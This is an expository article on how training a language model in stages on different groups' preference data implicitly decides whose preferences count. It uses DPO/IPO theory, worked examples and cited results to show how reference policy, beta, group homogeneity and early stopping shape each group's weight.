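# Training order as a hidden rule for combining the preferences of different groups

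## How training in stages becomes a way of combining preferences

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns in two broad phases. In pretraining, it learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. In post-training, its developers adjust it to give answers people would want. Much of this adjustment relies on people reading two answers to the same question and marking the better one. These people often disagree, and developers often use their judgments in several consecutive training runs. If each run uses the judgments of a different group, the order of the runs can affect whose preferences the finished model follows, even if nobody chose the order for that purpose.

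### From comparisons to a trained model

Preference training starts with a dataset of prompts, each with two responses and a label recording which one a person preferred. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest such datasets, Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons from annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The paper gives the example of the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss". Some users want a reply that draws on their faith, while others want a secular one about healing taking time. Two annotators can therefore give opposite labels to the same pair, and both labels accurately record what the annotator wanted.

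To learn from such labels, a developer needs an assumption that ties them to a quantity a training run can maximise. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every response y a hidden reward r(y), and the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(y₁)) / (exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂)))

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If the rewards differ by 1, the response with the higher reward has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88% chance. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so the labels can only determine differences between rewards.

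Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts this model to work. A developer starts from a model already fine-tuned on good example answers, fits a reward function to the preference dataset, and then trains the model to produce responses with high reward. Left alone, that last step would push the model towards whatever odd text happens to get a high reward, so the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the starting point. Treat the model as a policy π, meaning a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, and call the starting model the reference policy, π_ref. The training run then maximises

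average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one, and β sets the price of moving.

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, made the basis of a simpler training method. For a single prompt, the best policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

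where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Solve the formula for r(y), put the result back into the objective, and the objective becomes β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the maximum.

The response's score is r(y)/β, and the new policy is proportional to the reference policy times exp(score). Suppose the reference policy splits its probability evenly between two responses with scores 1 and 0. Training moves the split to 73–27. If the reference policy had given the higher-scoring response only 10%, the same scores would raise it to about 23%. The final policy therefore depends heavily on the policy training starts from.

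Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues built on this solution, skips the separate reward function. Since the closed form links every reward to a policy, they turned it around and read the reward off the policy itself, as β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant that cancels in any comparison. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)] )

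where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and pushes harder on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. DPO and RLHF aim at the same ideal policy. Real training stops short of it, because data and computing time are finite and because one set of network weights has to serve every prompt at once.

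### One model for people who disagree

Social choice theory is the study of how individual inputs, such as votes and preferences, combine into collective outputs, such as group decisions (List, 2013, *Social choice theory*). An aggregation rule is a method for combining them, and the choice of rule can matter as much as the votes. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 ballots that rank options A, B and C. Under the Borda count, which awards points by rank, C wins. Under instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, A wins. Under ranked pairs, which uses head-to-head majorities, B wins.

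A developer who fits one model to people who disagree is choosing how to combine their preferences, whether or not the developer thinks of it that way. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of the students who give feedback come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose these high-income students make up 80% of the group, and everyone labels according to their own interest. The dataset then has four labels against mentioning the Pell Grant for every one in favour, and a Bradley–Terry fit turns that ratio into a reward gap of log 4, or about 1.4.

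The fit would produce exactly the same gap if all the students were alike and nearly indifferent, each choosing the other content four times in five. Labels don't record who gave them, so a divided population and a hesitant one can yield identical data. In both cases, the resulting chatbot mentions the grant less often. This is a fair summary of what people want if they are all hesitant, but if they are divided, it sets how much the low-income students' needs count without anyone having decided that.

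Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that fitting all the data together in this way ranks responses much as a Borda count would. An and Du (2026) generalise the point in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, writing that every preference-learning objective "implicitly defines a collective decision rule". Conitzer and colleagues call the usual practice with diverse annotators a "rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation".

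Treating disagreement between annotators as mostly noise, and averaging it out, seems right where a question has a correct answer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, accept that methods with a single reward have worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree. Averaging is much less convincing for judgments of tone, offence or advice. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate model responses to gender-related prompts, and found disagreement in 85.3% of cases. That figure overstates the conflict, since a rating of 4 beside a rating of 5 counts as disagreement. But the ratings also differed by gender and politics, which noise would not explain. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic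 than women did, and conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did.

Ali and colleagues also fine-tuned separate models on the ratings of different groups. The models differed by 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points on measures of toxicity and emotional awareness, depending on which groups they compared. These gaps are modest, but they mean that the choice of whose ratings to use affects the model.

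A constituency here means a group of people whose preferences form one dataset. Its members may disagree with each other. Within the groups that Ali and colleagues compared, agreement on toxicity was weak, with Krippendorff's alpha ranging from 0.33 to 0.44 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). The scores that a constituency's dataset implies are therefore already a compromise among its members, even before any other group's preferences are considered.

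### Pooled training and training in stages

A developer with datasets from several constituencies and a single model to train has two obvious options. In pooled training, the developer mixes all the comparisons into one dataset and trains once. In staged training, the developer trains the model on one dataset, then trains the resulting model on the next, and so on through all the datasets, with each run called a stage.

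Training in stages has a practical appeal. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* that developers collect preference data for different purposes under different protocols, and want to add new objectives without retraining from scratch. If a model was finished in March and new data arrive in June, training on the new data alone takes less compute than retraining on everything.

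Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025) set the procedure out formally in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*. Training begins with an original policy π₀. Stage k trains on dataset k, using the policy from stage k − 1 as both the starting point and the reference policy. With this moving reference, each stage's penalty discourages departures from the latest model, and the original model drops out of the objective after the first stage. A developer could instead use a fixed reference, penalizing every stage for its distance from π₀. A moving reference penalizes a later stage for undoing earlier training but not for preserving it, whereas a fixed reference lowers the penalty when a stage undoes earlier training by moving back towards π₀.

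Most research on implicit aggregation concerns the loss function. An and Du, for example, sort training methods by their losses and match each loss to a voting rule. A loss function does not specify the order in which datasets arrive. In staged training, that order can affect the result through the starting point and the reference policy. Two developers with the same loss, data and original model could in principle end up with different models because one trained on group 1 first and the other on group 2.

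Few experiments train a model on the preferences of different groups of people one after another. Researchers usually sequence objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, or datasets from different sources. In one comparison in *STAGE* (2026), a model goes through fifteen consecutive stages, one for each data source, from easy to hard and, in a separate run, from hard to easy. That order doesn't depend on which groups the data represent. Data suitable for an experiment with groups do exist. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) turned answers to a long-running international values survey into roughly 500,000 synthetic comparisons, with 100 survey respondents for each of 20 countries. In a test with five of the countries, a simple classifier could tell which country a respondent came from 78% of the time, against 20% by chance, so the datasets carry distinct national preferences.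 Agarwal and colleagues then used DPO to train a separate model for each country they tested. Training one model for all five would require combining the datasets, and running DPO on one country after another would be among the easiest ways to do that.

The intuition that the country trained on last would have an advantage rests largely on the observation that later training erodes earlier training, which establishes less than it seems to. The reasoning is that this country's data shaped the model most recently, and no later stage pulled the model elsewhere. A developer who believed in this advantage might put the most important dataset at the end, and a group that believed in it might lobby for the final slot.

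### Forgetting and the position effect

Forgetting is the drop in a model's fit to an earlier dataset during a later stage of training. Researchers can measure it by testing one model before and after the later stage. The position effect is how much better or worse the final model fits a dataset when that dataset comes last instead of first. Measuring it requires training two models through every stage, in opposite orders, and comparing the finished models. Only the position effect is relevant to whether a group should want its dataset to come last.

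Results from Bhandari and colleagues show how far apart the two can be. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using DPO with a moving reference on two halves of the public HH-RLHF dataset. Annotators had picked the more helpful response in one half and the more harmless response in the other. Because helpfulness and harmlessness are objectives, the results illustrate the distinction but are not direct evidence about groups of people. Accuracy here is the share of test pairs on which training strengthened the model's preference for the response annotators chose, compared with the original model, so 50% is neutral.

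| Dataset | Trained first: after its own stage | Trained first: final model | Trained last: final model | Forgetting | Position effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 67.0% | 61.4% | 59.7% | 5.6 points | −1.7 points |
| Helpfulness | 66.1% | 55.4% | 57.8% | 10.7 points | +2.4 points |

Harmlessness finished with higher accuracy when it was trained first, even though the helpfulness stage then erased 5.6 points of what the model had learned. Someone who saw only that sequence might conclude from the loss that going first had hurt harmlessness. When harmlessness was trained last, it finished lower, at 59.7%, because the helpfulness stage had already reduced its accuracy to 41.1%, well below neutral. The harmlessness stage then gained 18.6 points, slightly more than the 17.0 it gained when it started from the original model, but this was not enough to make up for the lower starting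 point.

Helpfulness did 2.4 points better when it was trained last. Both position effects are small and come from one pair of datasets, so they are weak evidence for a general rule. But their opposite signs are a reason not to infer an advantage for the last group from evidence of forgetting alone. Training order would systematically favour the last group only if the position effect were positive whichever group was last.

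### A running example

The following invented example compares different training procedures on the same preferences. It has one prompt and three possible responses, A, B and C. The original model gives each response a probability of 1/3. Two groups disagree about the responses, a majority with 80% of the people and a minority with 20%.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
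| Majority group's score (80% of people) | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Minority group's score (20% of people) | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |

A is the majority's favourite, B is the minority's, and C is the compromise. For the prompt about a loss, A could be a secular reply, B a religious one, and C a reply that offers comfort and leaves room for either view. Zhang and colleagues used much the same design in a survey of 15,000 people, who saw two responses from opposite poles of a value dimension, a balanced response, and a standard model's default answer. In every country surveyed, people's average choices clustered around the balanced position, but a substantial share were far towards each pole.

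With β set to 1, scores equal rewards, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the table into choice probabilities. A member of the majority picks A over C 62% of the time and C over B 82% of the time. A member of the minority picks B over C 62% of the time and C over A 82% of the time. Both groups therefore like C nearly as much as their own favourite and far more than the other group's.

The equal starting probabilities are a simplification, because a real original model would probably favour A or B from the start. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 language models and found that their English responses leaned almost entirely towards secular and self-expressive values, a range that matched only 41% of the human preferences in the survey.

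A score measures how much a group's data favours a response. It doesn't depend on the group's size, so the 80/20 split between majority and minority doesn't affect the scores. Group size can affect the final model only through the training procedure. In pooled training, it does so when each group supplies comparisons in proportion to its size, because the majority then provides four labels for every one from the minority. In staged training, each group has its own stage, and it is much less obvious how group size would affect the model.

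## When the order of training has no effect

The order of the stages does not affect the final model if every stage uses a moving reference and reaches the exact optimum for its dataset. Tamine and colleagues proved this for a family of preference-training methods that includes DPO. Under these conditions, training on each group's data adds that group's scores to the logarithms of the model's probabilities, and the sum is the same in any order. Real training never quite reaches the exact optimum, but the result is still a useful baseline because any effect of order must come from violating one of the conditions.

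### Why a group's scores don't depend on the starting model

The proof rests on a feature of the loss. Suppose a stage trains on group i's dataset with reference policy ρ. For each response, let h(y) = log(π(y)/ρ(y)), which is positive if the new policy π makes the response more likely than the reference did. The methods that the theorem covers all minimise

average of g( β × [h(y⁺) − h(y⁻)] )

over the comparisons in the dataset, where g is a convex function. Setting g(t) = −log σ(t) gives the DPO loss. Setting g(t) = (t − ½)² gives identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant that becomes important below.

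The reference policy appears in this loss only inside h, so we can treat h as the unknown and find the scores f(y) that minimize the average. This problem depends on the group's comparisons, g, and β, but not on the reference policy or the starting model. Its solution, f_i, is fixed only up to a constant for each prompt, as rewards are. For DPO, f_i is the reward divided by β.

It remains to show that some policy has these scores. For any reference ρ that gives every response at least some probability, take

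π(y) = ρ(y) × exp(f_i(y)) / Z

The log-ratio of this policy is f_i(y) − log Z. Since log Z is the same for every response, it cancels in every comparison, so the policy has the same loss as f_i, which is the lowest any set of scores can reach. No other policy reaches this loss, because its log-ratios would have to equal f_i plus a constant, and the probabilities add up to one only if that constant is −log Z.

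Training on group i changes the log-odds between responses y and y′ by f_i(y) − f_i(y′), whatever the model's probabilities were when the stage began. Tamine and colleagues call this property reference independence. In the running example, the majority's stage multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(2), or about 7.4. This moves a model from an even split between A and B to 88–12, or from 12–88 to an even split.

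### Adding up the scores

The rest is a short induction. After the first stage, the policy is proportional to π₀ × exp(f₁). With a moving reference, that policy becomes the reference for the second stage, which multiplies it by exp(f₂) and produces a policy proportional to π₀ × exp(f₁ + f₂). Each further stage adds one more term to the exponent. After m stages,

π_final(y) = π₀(y) × exp(f₁(y) + f₂(y) + … + f_m(y)) / Z

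Reordering the groups reorders the terms of the sum and changes nothing else. This outcome is the sum rule.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) stated the same formula in *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs*, three months before Tamine and colleagues first posted their proof. They trained image-describing models in three stages, which they ordered from easy to hard and which did not represent different groups of people. By their formula, training from hard to easy would give the same final policy, so any benefit from their order must come from training that stops short of the exact optimum.

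If the majority's stage comes first in the running example, it moves the model from equal probabilities to 0.57 for A, 0.08 for B and 0.35 for C. The minority's stage then multiplies B's probability by 7.4 and C's by 4.5, leaves A's unchanged, and rescales all three to sum to 1, which gives 0.21 for A, 0.21 for B and 0.58 for C. If the minority's stage comes first, the intermediate probabilities are 0.08 for A, 0.57 for B and 0.35 for C, but the final probabilities are the same. C ends with the highest probability because its scores from the two groups add up to 3, while the scores for each group's favourite add up to 2.

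The example also shows a lot of forgetting. When the majority goes first, the model chooses A over C 62% of the time after the first stage, the same rate as members of the majority. After the minority's stage, it does so only 27% of the time. But the final model would be exactly the same if the majority went last, so the position effect is zero.

The sum rule also holds for RLHF with an explicit reward function. Resetting the reference after each stage adds up the groups' scores because this form of RLHF has the closed-form solution from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO.

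### When a group has no finite or unique scores

Tamine and colleagues assume that each group's loss has a finite minimum and that only one set of scores, up to a constant, reaches it. Either assumption can easily fail.

DPO's loss has no finite minimum when a group's labels are unanimous, because the Bradley–Terry model gives a response a 100% chance of winning only if its reward is infinitely higher than the other's. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that the optimal policy then gives the losing response a probability of zero, however large the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. They also trained a small policy that chose among three responses, using one label for each pair, and the labels formed a consistent ranking. DPO pushed the probability of the top response to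 1 at every penalty setting they tried.

Unanimous labels are common in small samples, even when the group is divided. If 80% of a group prefers one response and five members label the pair, all five will choose that response about a third of the time. Many datasets have just one label per pair, so their labels are always unanimous.

A unanimous group overrides any group with finite scores, whichever is trained first. If two unanimous groups disagree, the sum contains both plus infinity and minus infinity, so it is undefined. If the first stage were carried out exactly, it would leave one response with zero probability, and the second stage would have to divide by that zero. In practice, training stops at a large but finite score gap, whose size depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. The balance between the groups then depends partly on how long the developer trained on each,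 which is unrelated to their preferences.

IPO avoids this problem because its scores are bounded. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact solution, in which a response's score is its average chance of being preferred to the responses in the comparison data, divided by the penalty setting. With two responses and a penalty setting of 1, even a unanimous group produces a score gap of ½, which moves an even split to 62–38. The score gaps from two unanimous groups with opposite preferences cancel exactly, and the sum rule applies.

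The other half of the assumption fails when comparisons are missing, for IPO as well as DPO. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a case with three responses where the data compare only two of them. Any policy with the right ratio between those two minimises the loss, whatever probability it gives the third. To avoid this, a group needs a chain of comparisons that connects all the responses. Comparing A with B and B with C also determines the score gap between A and C, so the group doesn't have to compare every pair.

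Suppose the minority in the running example had compared only A and B. Its labels would put B's score 2 points above A's but would not determine C's score. If training happened to give C the same score as A in the minority's scores, the final model would give C a probability of 0.23. If C had the same score as B instead, that probability would be 0.69.

For a language model, this is close to the normal situation. A prompt has an enormous number of possible responses, and a dataset typically compares only a few of them. Different datasets may not even share prompts. In the helpfulness and harmlessness data that Bhandari and colleagues used, the overlap in prompts was 0.86%, although these data represent objectives rather than groups of people. If each response to each prompt had its own independent score, two such datasets would have almost nothing to combine. They affect each other because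 the network generalises from one dataset to the other, and the theorem doesn't describe that generalisation.

### What a fixed reference does

Suppose now that the developer keeps the original model as the reference at every stage. Reference independence still holds, but ρ is now π₀ each time. If stage k reaches its exact optimum, the policy is

π_k(y) = π₀(y) × exp(f_k(y)) / Z

The DPO loss depends on the reference policy and the labels, not on the weights at the start of a run. When the optimum is unique, exact training therefore reaches it from any starting point, and each stage erases the effect of the one before. The result depends only on the final group's scores, so this is the last-only rule.

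The two rules give very different results in the running example:

| Reference | Last group | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | Minority | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Moving | Majority | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Fixed | Minority | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Fixed | Majority | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.35 |

Comparing A and B shows why the results differ. After the majority's stage, A leads B by 2 in log-odds. The minority's scores shift the log-odds by 2 toward B, relative to the reference policy. A moving reference has A ahead by 2, so the minority's stage produces a tie. A fixed reference has A and B level, so the minority's stage must undo everything the majority's stage did and continue until B leads by 2.

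The belief that the last group wins is therefore correct when training is exact and the reference is fixed, but wrong when the reference moves. With a fixed reference, a group with only 20% of the people can determine the result. In code, the only difference may be which saved model the developer loads as the reference.

Developers choose the reference model for reasons that have little to do with whose preferences should count. Bhandari and colleagues used a moving reference because it mirrors practical pipelines. Li and colleagues used one because they expected difficult examples in later stages to destabilise training if the reference was still the original model. Both reasons are sensible, but using a moving reference also brings the result closer to the sum rule, while keeping the original reference brings it closer to the last-only rule.

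Chen and colleagues analyse a reference between the fixed and moving ones. It is proportional to π_prev^α × π₀^(1−α), where π_prev is the latest policy, so an α of 0 gives a fixed reference and an α of 1 gives a moving one. They study repeated rounds of training on the preferences of a single population, but the same algebra works for a sequence of groups. Each new stage multiplies all the earlier scores by α and adds its own at full strength, which is the decay rule. With α at ½ and the minority last, the running example gives A 0.14, B 0.38 and C 0.48. With the same α and five groups, the first group's scores count for a sixteenth as much as the last group's.

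### Order-free training is not pooled training

Tamine and colleagues note that even when order doesn't matter and optimisation is exact, training in stages isn't necessarily equivalent to training on all the data at once. Training in stages finds a separate set of scores for each group and adds them up, while training on the pooled data finds one set that fits everyone's labels as well as possible.

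Suppose β is 1 and three groups of equal size each prefer one response to another 60% of the time. Their pooled labels also favour that response 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry fit to these labels gives a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, so a model that starts with an even split ends up choosing the response 60% of the time. If the model trains on the groups in sequence instead, each group adds its own gap of 0.41, for a total of 1.22, and the model chooses the response 77% of the time. With ten such groups, it would choose the response 98% of the time, although each group prefers it only 60% of the time.

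Multiplying odds in this way is right for independent pieces of evidence about a fact, but not for preferences about tone or religious content. Three independent pieces of evidence, each favouring a conclusion by 60 to 40, justify 77% confidence in it if the two possibilities started out equally likely. But if 60% of each group wants a secular reply, then 60% of all the people want one, not 77%. This compounding is a problem for a developer who wants the model's replies to reflect the division of opinion, though it may not matter to one who wants the model always to give the more popular reply.

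Chen and colleagues study the long-run effect of compounding in a model of repeated IPO training, where part of the comparison data comes from the current policy and people's preferences form a consistent ranking. They prove that when the reference moves all the way to the latest policy each round, "preference advantages accumulate additively across iterations", until nearly all the probability is on the top response. They also simulated 3,000 rounds on 4,924 sets of preferences built from human ratings. The final policies were much less varied when the reference moved further towards the latest policy. These simulations updated probabilities directly, without training a language model, so they are better evidence for the algebra than for how a real pipeline would behave.

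The sum rule also ignores the size of the groups. In the running example, A and B tie even though the majority has four times as many people as the minority. Pooled training with labels in proportion to group size, and each pair compared equally often, would give A 0.44, B 0.16 and C 0.40, so the most likely response would be A, the majority's favourite, instead of C, the compromise. Group size explains only part of the difference. If the groups were equally large, pooled training would put C first with 0.43, compared with 0.58 under the sum rule. The remaining gap comes from compounding, since both groups like C.

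Because each stage counts once, the result depends on how the developer divides people into groups. If the developer randomly splits one large group's dataset in half and trains on each half as a separate stage, the group's influence doubles, because each half implies roughly the same scores as the whole. Merging two small groups into one dataset has the opposite effect. Training on twenty countries one after another gives each country one stage, regardless of population. Grouping the same people and labels by continent would produce a different model.

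In the one direct comparison that Tamine and colleagues ran, on a model with 135 million parameters, pooled and staged training produced different rankings for only 1.3% to 3.0% of test pairs. This is limited evidence that order has little effect. A count of changed rankings would miss the move from 60% to 77% in the example with three groups, because both procedures rank the same response higher. The datasets were also slices of one public collection, divided by where the prompts came from, and didn't represent groups with opposing preferences.

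### Hidden weights

Every group has one term in the sum, but the terms can differ greatly in size, partly because groups whose members agree more contribute larger terms. At β = 1, a group that splits 60–40 contributes a score gap of 0.41, while a group that splits 90–10 contributes 2.20. Five groups that each favour a response by 60–40 have a combined gap of 2.03, so one group that opposes it by 90–10 outweighs all five.

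The rule rewards groups for being homogeneous, which is different from respecting strong feelings. A group can agree almost unanimously on a trivial preference for shorter paragraphs and split evenly on a question that every member cares about deeply. A diverse group will tend to have weaker scores than a narrow one, even if it is far larger.

Careless labelling also narrows the score gap. If annotators mistakenly reverse a random tenth of the labels from the group with the 90–10 split, the split in the data falls to 82–18 and the score gap falls from 2.20 to 1.52. That group loses almost a third of its influence on the question. Paying for better annotators in one country than in another would therefore shift the model towards the first country's preferences.

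The penalty setting β weights a group more directly, since a score is the reward divided by β. Halving β for one stage doubles that group's scores. In the running example, training the majority with β = 2 and the minority with β = 1 gives probabilities of 0.14 for A, 0.38 for B and 0.48 for C. The half-moving reference produced the same probabilities with the minority last, because it also halved the majority's influence.

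The usual values of β also make exact training far more extreme than the examples above suggest. Li and colleagues trained with β = 0.1, as Tamine and colleagues did in their main experiments. In DPO at that setting, a 60–40 preference becomes a score gap of 4.1, so exact pooled training would choose the preferred response 98% of the time. Halpern and colleagues similarly point out that in reward learning generally, when the penalty is weak, a small difference in reward can move a large amount of probability, which magnifies any errors made in aggregation.

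A developer could choose β to give each group the weight it should have. Setting β to 1.25 for the majority and 5 for the minority multiplies their scores by 0.8 and 0.2, which match their shares of the population. The running example then gives A 0.45, B 0.14 and C 0.41, close to the result of pooled training. The order still has no effect, as long as each value of β stays with its group. But a developer might tie β to a group's position in the sequence, for example by raising it at each stage to protect what the model has already learned. Swapping two groups would then swap their weights, so the order would matter again even with a moving reference and exact training.

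## Why order matters when groups share parameters and training is limited

The sum rule assumes that training can change each response's score independently and that every stage runs to its exact optimum. Neither assumption holds for any language model. A language model uses the same weights to answer all prompts, so training on one group's prompts also changes its answers to another group's. Developers also stop each stage after a limited number of steps. Small linear models are simple enough that one can calculate by hand how shared weights and limited training affect each group's influence.

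### What a stage does to shared weights

Suppose a model describes each pair of responses by a list of numbers x, called features, and computes the score gap between the two responses as w·x, where w is the list of weights. A group's dataset contains a set of pairs and a target gap for each. If the model has more weights than the dataset has pairs, many settings of w fit the data perfectly.

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, worked out which of these settings a stage ends on. Gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest, settles on the perfect fit closest to where it started. In geometric terms, it projects the current weights onto the set of solutions for the current dataset. For a dataset with one pair and a target gap y, the result is

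w_new = w_old + x × (y − w_old·x) / (x·x)

The weights move only along x, and only as far as they need to.

This analysis covers ordinary regression with a squared error. IPO's loss is also a squared error, so the result carries over to IPO with a linear model and a fixed reference. At a penalty setting of ½, IPO's target gap is 1 for a unanimous group and 0 for an evenly split one. In this example, group 1 is unanimous about a pair with features (1, 0), and group 2 is evenly split on a pair with features (0.8, 0.6). The original model has weights (0, 0), so it scores both options in each pair equally.

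If group 1 goes first, its stage moves the weights to (1, 0). This gives group 1 its gap of 1, but it also creates a gap of 0.8 on group 2's pair because the two pairs share features. Group 2's stage then subtracts 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6), which leaves weights of (0.36, −0.48). Group 2 now has the gap it wants, 0, but group 1's gap has fallen to 0.36.

If group 2 goes first, its stage leaves the weights unchanged because the original model is already indifferent on its pair. Group 1's stage then moves the weights to (1, 0), which leaves group 2 with a gap of 0.8.

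| Training | Group 1's gap (target 1) | Group 2's gap (target 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1, then group 2 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Group 2, then group 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Pooled | 1 | 0 |

Group 1 wants a 73–27 probability split and gets 59–41 if it goes first. Group 2 wants 50–50 and gets 69–31 if it goes first. A group that is content with the original model does badly by going first, because training on its data doesn't change the model and nothing prevents later training from changing the group's answers.

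The two groups' requests are compatible. Weights of (1, −1.33) satisfy both, and pooled training would find them. The losses in the first two rows come entirely from training on one dataset at a time.

Group 1's training still affects the final weights, because the last-only rule assumes a unique optimum and there isn't one here. Group 2's data determine only one direction in the space of weights, so the changes from group 1's stage survive in the other directions. With a fixed reference and shared weights, the final model therefore matches the last group's data exactly, while earlier groups influence only what those data leave undetermined.

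Going last gives a group in this model the lowest possible error, because the last stage always fits its dataset perfectly. Forgetting and the position effect are also the same size. Group 1's error grows by 0.64 when group 2 follows it, and group 1 would avoid exactly that increase by swapping places. In *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, Kwapong (2026) found nearly the same match in small networks that learned to tell pairs of images apart. Across three image datasets, the rank correlation between how much a task was forgotten and how much order affected it was between 0.96 and 1.00. Kwapong describes this as close to true by construction, since a task that comes last ends near its own optimum.

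The match no longer holds when the last stage stops well short of that optimum, as the harmlessness stage did in Bhandari and colleagues' results.

Preference labels usually record which response won, not how large the gap should be. *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2023) extends the projection account to such labels. With a very weak penalty for moving the weights, a stage ends, up to an overall scale, at the nearest weights that rank every pair correctly by a set margin. If the model already ranks a group's pairs correctly by that margin, the stage changes nothing, so groups that agree disturb each other less than under squared error. Groups that disagree on similar pairs still interfere with each other. Suppose group 1 wants a gap of at least 1 on its pair and group 2 wants a gap of −1 or lower on its pair. Whichever group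 is trained on first ends with its pair ranked the wrong way round, by 0.44, even though weights of (1, −3) would satisfy both.

### Overlap, repetition and long sequences

The loss of 0.64 is the square of the overlap between the pairs. Training on group 1's pair also affects group 2's pair, by a factor of 0.8, and group 2's correction affects group 1's pair by the same factor. If the pairs shared no features, the overlap would be zero and the order would not matter. How close real preference datasets come to zero overlap has to be measured.

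Evron and colleagues found that after one pass through two datasets, forgetting is worst at intermediate overlap, because nearly the same weights fit very similar datasets, and unrelated datasets don't interfere. This is a bound that assumes weights of moderate size can fit both datasets, which excludes groups that want different things on nearly identical prompts. For these groups, greater similarity brings the result closer to the last-only rule. If the overlap in the example were 0.99 instead of 0.8, group 1 would keep only 2% of its gap after group 2's stage. Weights that satisfy both groups would still exist, but they would be more than four times as large.

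Repeating the sequence helps if the groups' requests are compatible. Each further cycle of group 1 then group 2 multiplies group 1's remaining error by 0.64, so the error falls from 0.64 after one cycle to 0.41 after two and 0.11 after five. With an overlap of 0.99, halving the error would take about 35 cycles.

Repeating the stages doesn't help if the groups want opposite gaps on the same pair. Each stage then undoes the one before, and the developer ends up with the version of whichever group came last.

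With two groups, such a cycle is nearly a hidden compromise, because the weights alternate between the two closest points of the groups' solution sets. Baillon, Combettes and Cominetti (2011), in *There is no variational characterization of the cycles*, proved that this doesn't extend to three or more groups. They studied repeated projections onto convex sets, such as the solution sets above, and showed that no function always has the resulting cycles as its minimisers once there are at least three sets and two dimensions. In this model, then, cyclic training on three irreconcilable groups doesn't minimise any single measure of total dissatisfaction that works for every set of groups.

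Training on many groups in sequence can go badly even when one set of weights would satisfy all of them. Evron and colleagues constructed sequences in which average forgetting approaches its maximum as the number of datasets grows. Each dataset resembles the next, so every stage makes only a small correction, and the model never gets much closer to the joint solution. But the corrections gradually turn the remaining error until it has no effect on the fit to the last dataset while still harming the fit to most of the earlier ones. If ten equal stages turn the error through 90 degrees, it keeps 88% of its length, and with fifty stages it keeps 98%. Training on a chain of groups that each differ slightly from their neighbours could therefore leave most of them poorly served, even though no single stage did much damage.

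### Stages that stop early

Real stages rarely fit their data perfectly. Suppose each one covers only a fraction a of the distance from the current scores to the group's own scores. With a fixed reference, the scores after stage k are

s_k = (1 − a) × s_{k−1} + a × f_k

where s₀ is zero, the original model's position. Every later stage multiplies a group's contribution by 1 − a, which is the decay rule again, this time without anyone adjusting the reference. With a set to ½, four groups end up with weights of 6.25%, 12.5%, 25% and 50%, and the original model keeps the remaining 6.25%. The last group has eight times the weight of the first.

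In the running example with the majority first and the minority last, these half-finished stages give the majority a weight of 25% and the minority 50%. The final probabilities are 0.22 for A, 0.37 for B and 0.41 for C. Exact training with a fixed reference gave 0.08, 0.57 and 0.35, so stopping early moved the result towards the compromise.

The fraction a depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. If each step closes 1% of the remaining distance, a stage needs 69 steps to get halfway and 138 to get three-quarters of the way. Group size can therefore affect the result, because a developer who makes one pass through each dataset takes more steps on a larger one. Suppose the minority has enough data for 69 steps, and the majority, with four times as much data, gets 276. The majority's stage then covers 94% of the distance and the minority's covers 50%. If the minority goes last,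 the final weights are 47% for the majority and 50% for the minority. If it goes first, they are 94% and 3%. Neither order matches the population's 80–20 split, and the minority's weight is about sixteen times larger when it goes last.

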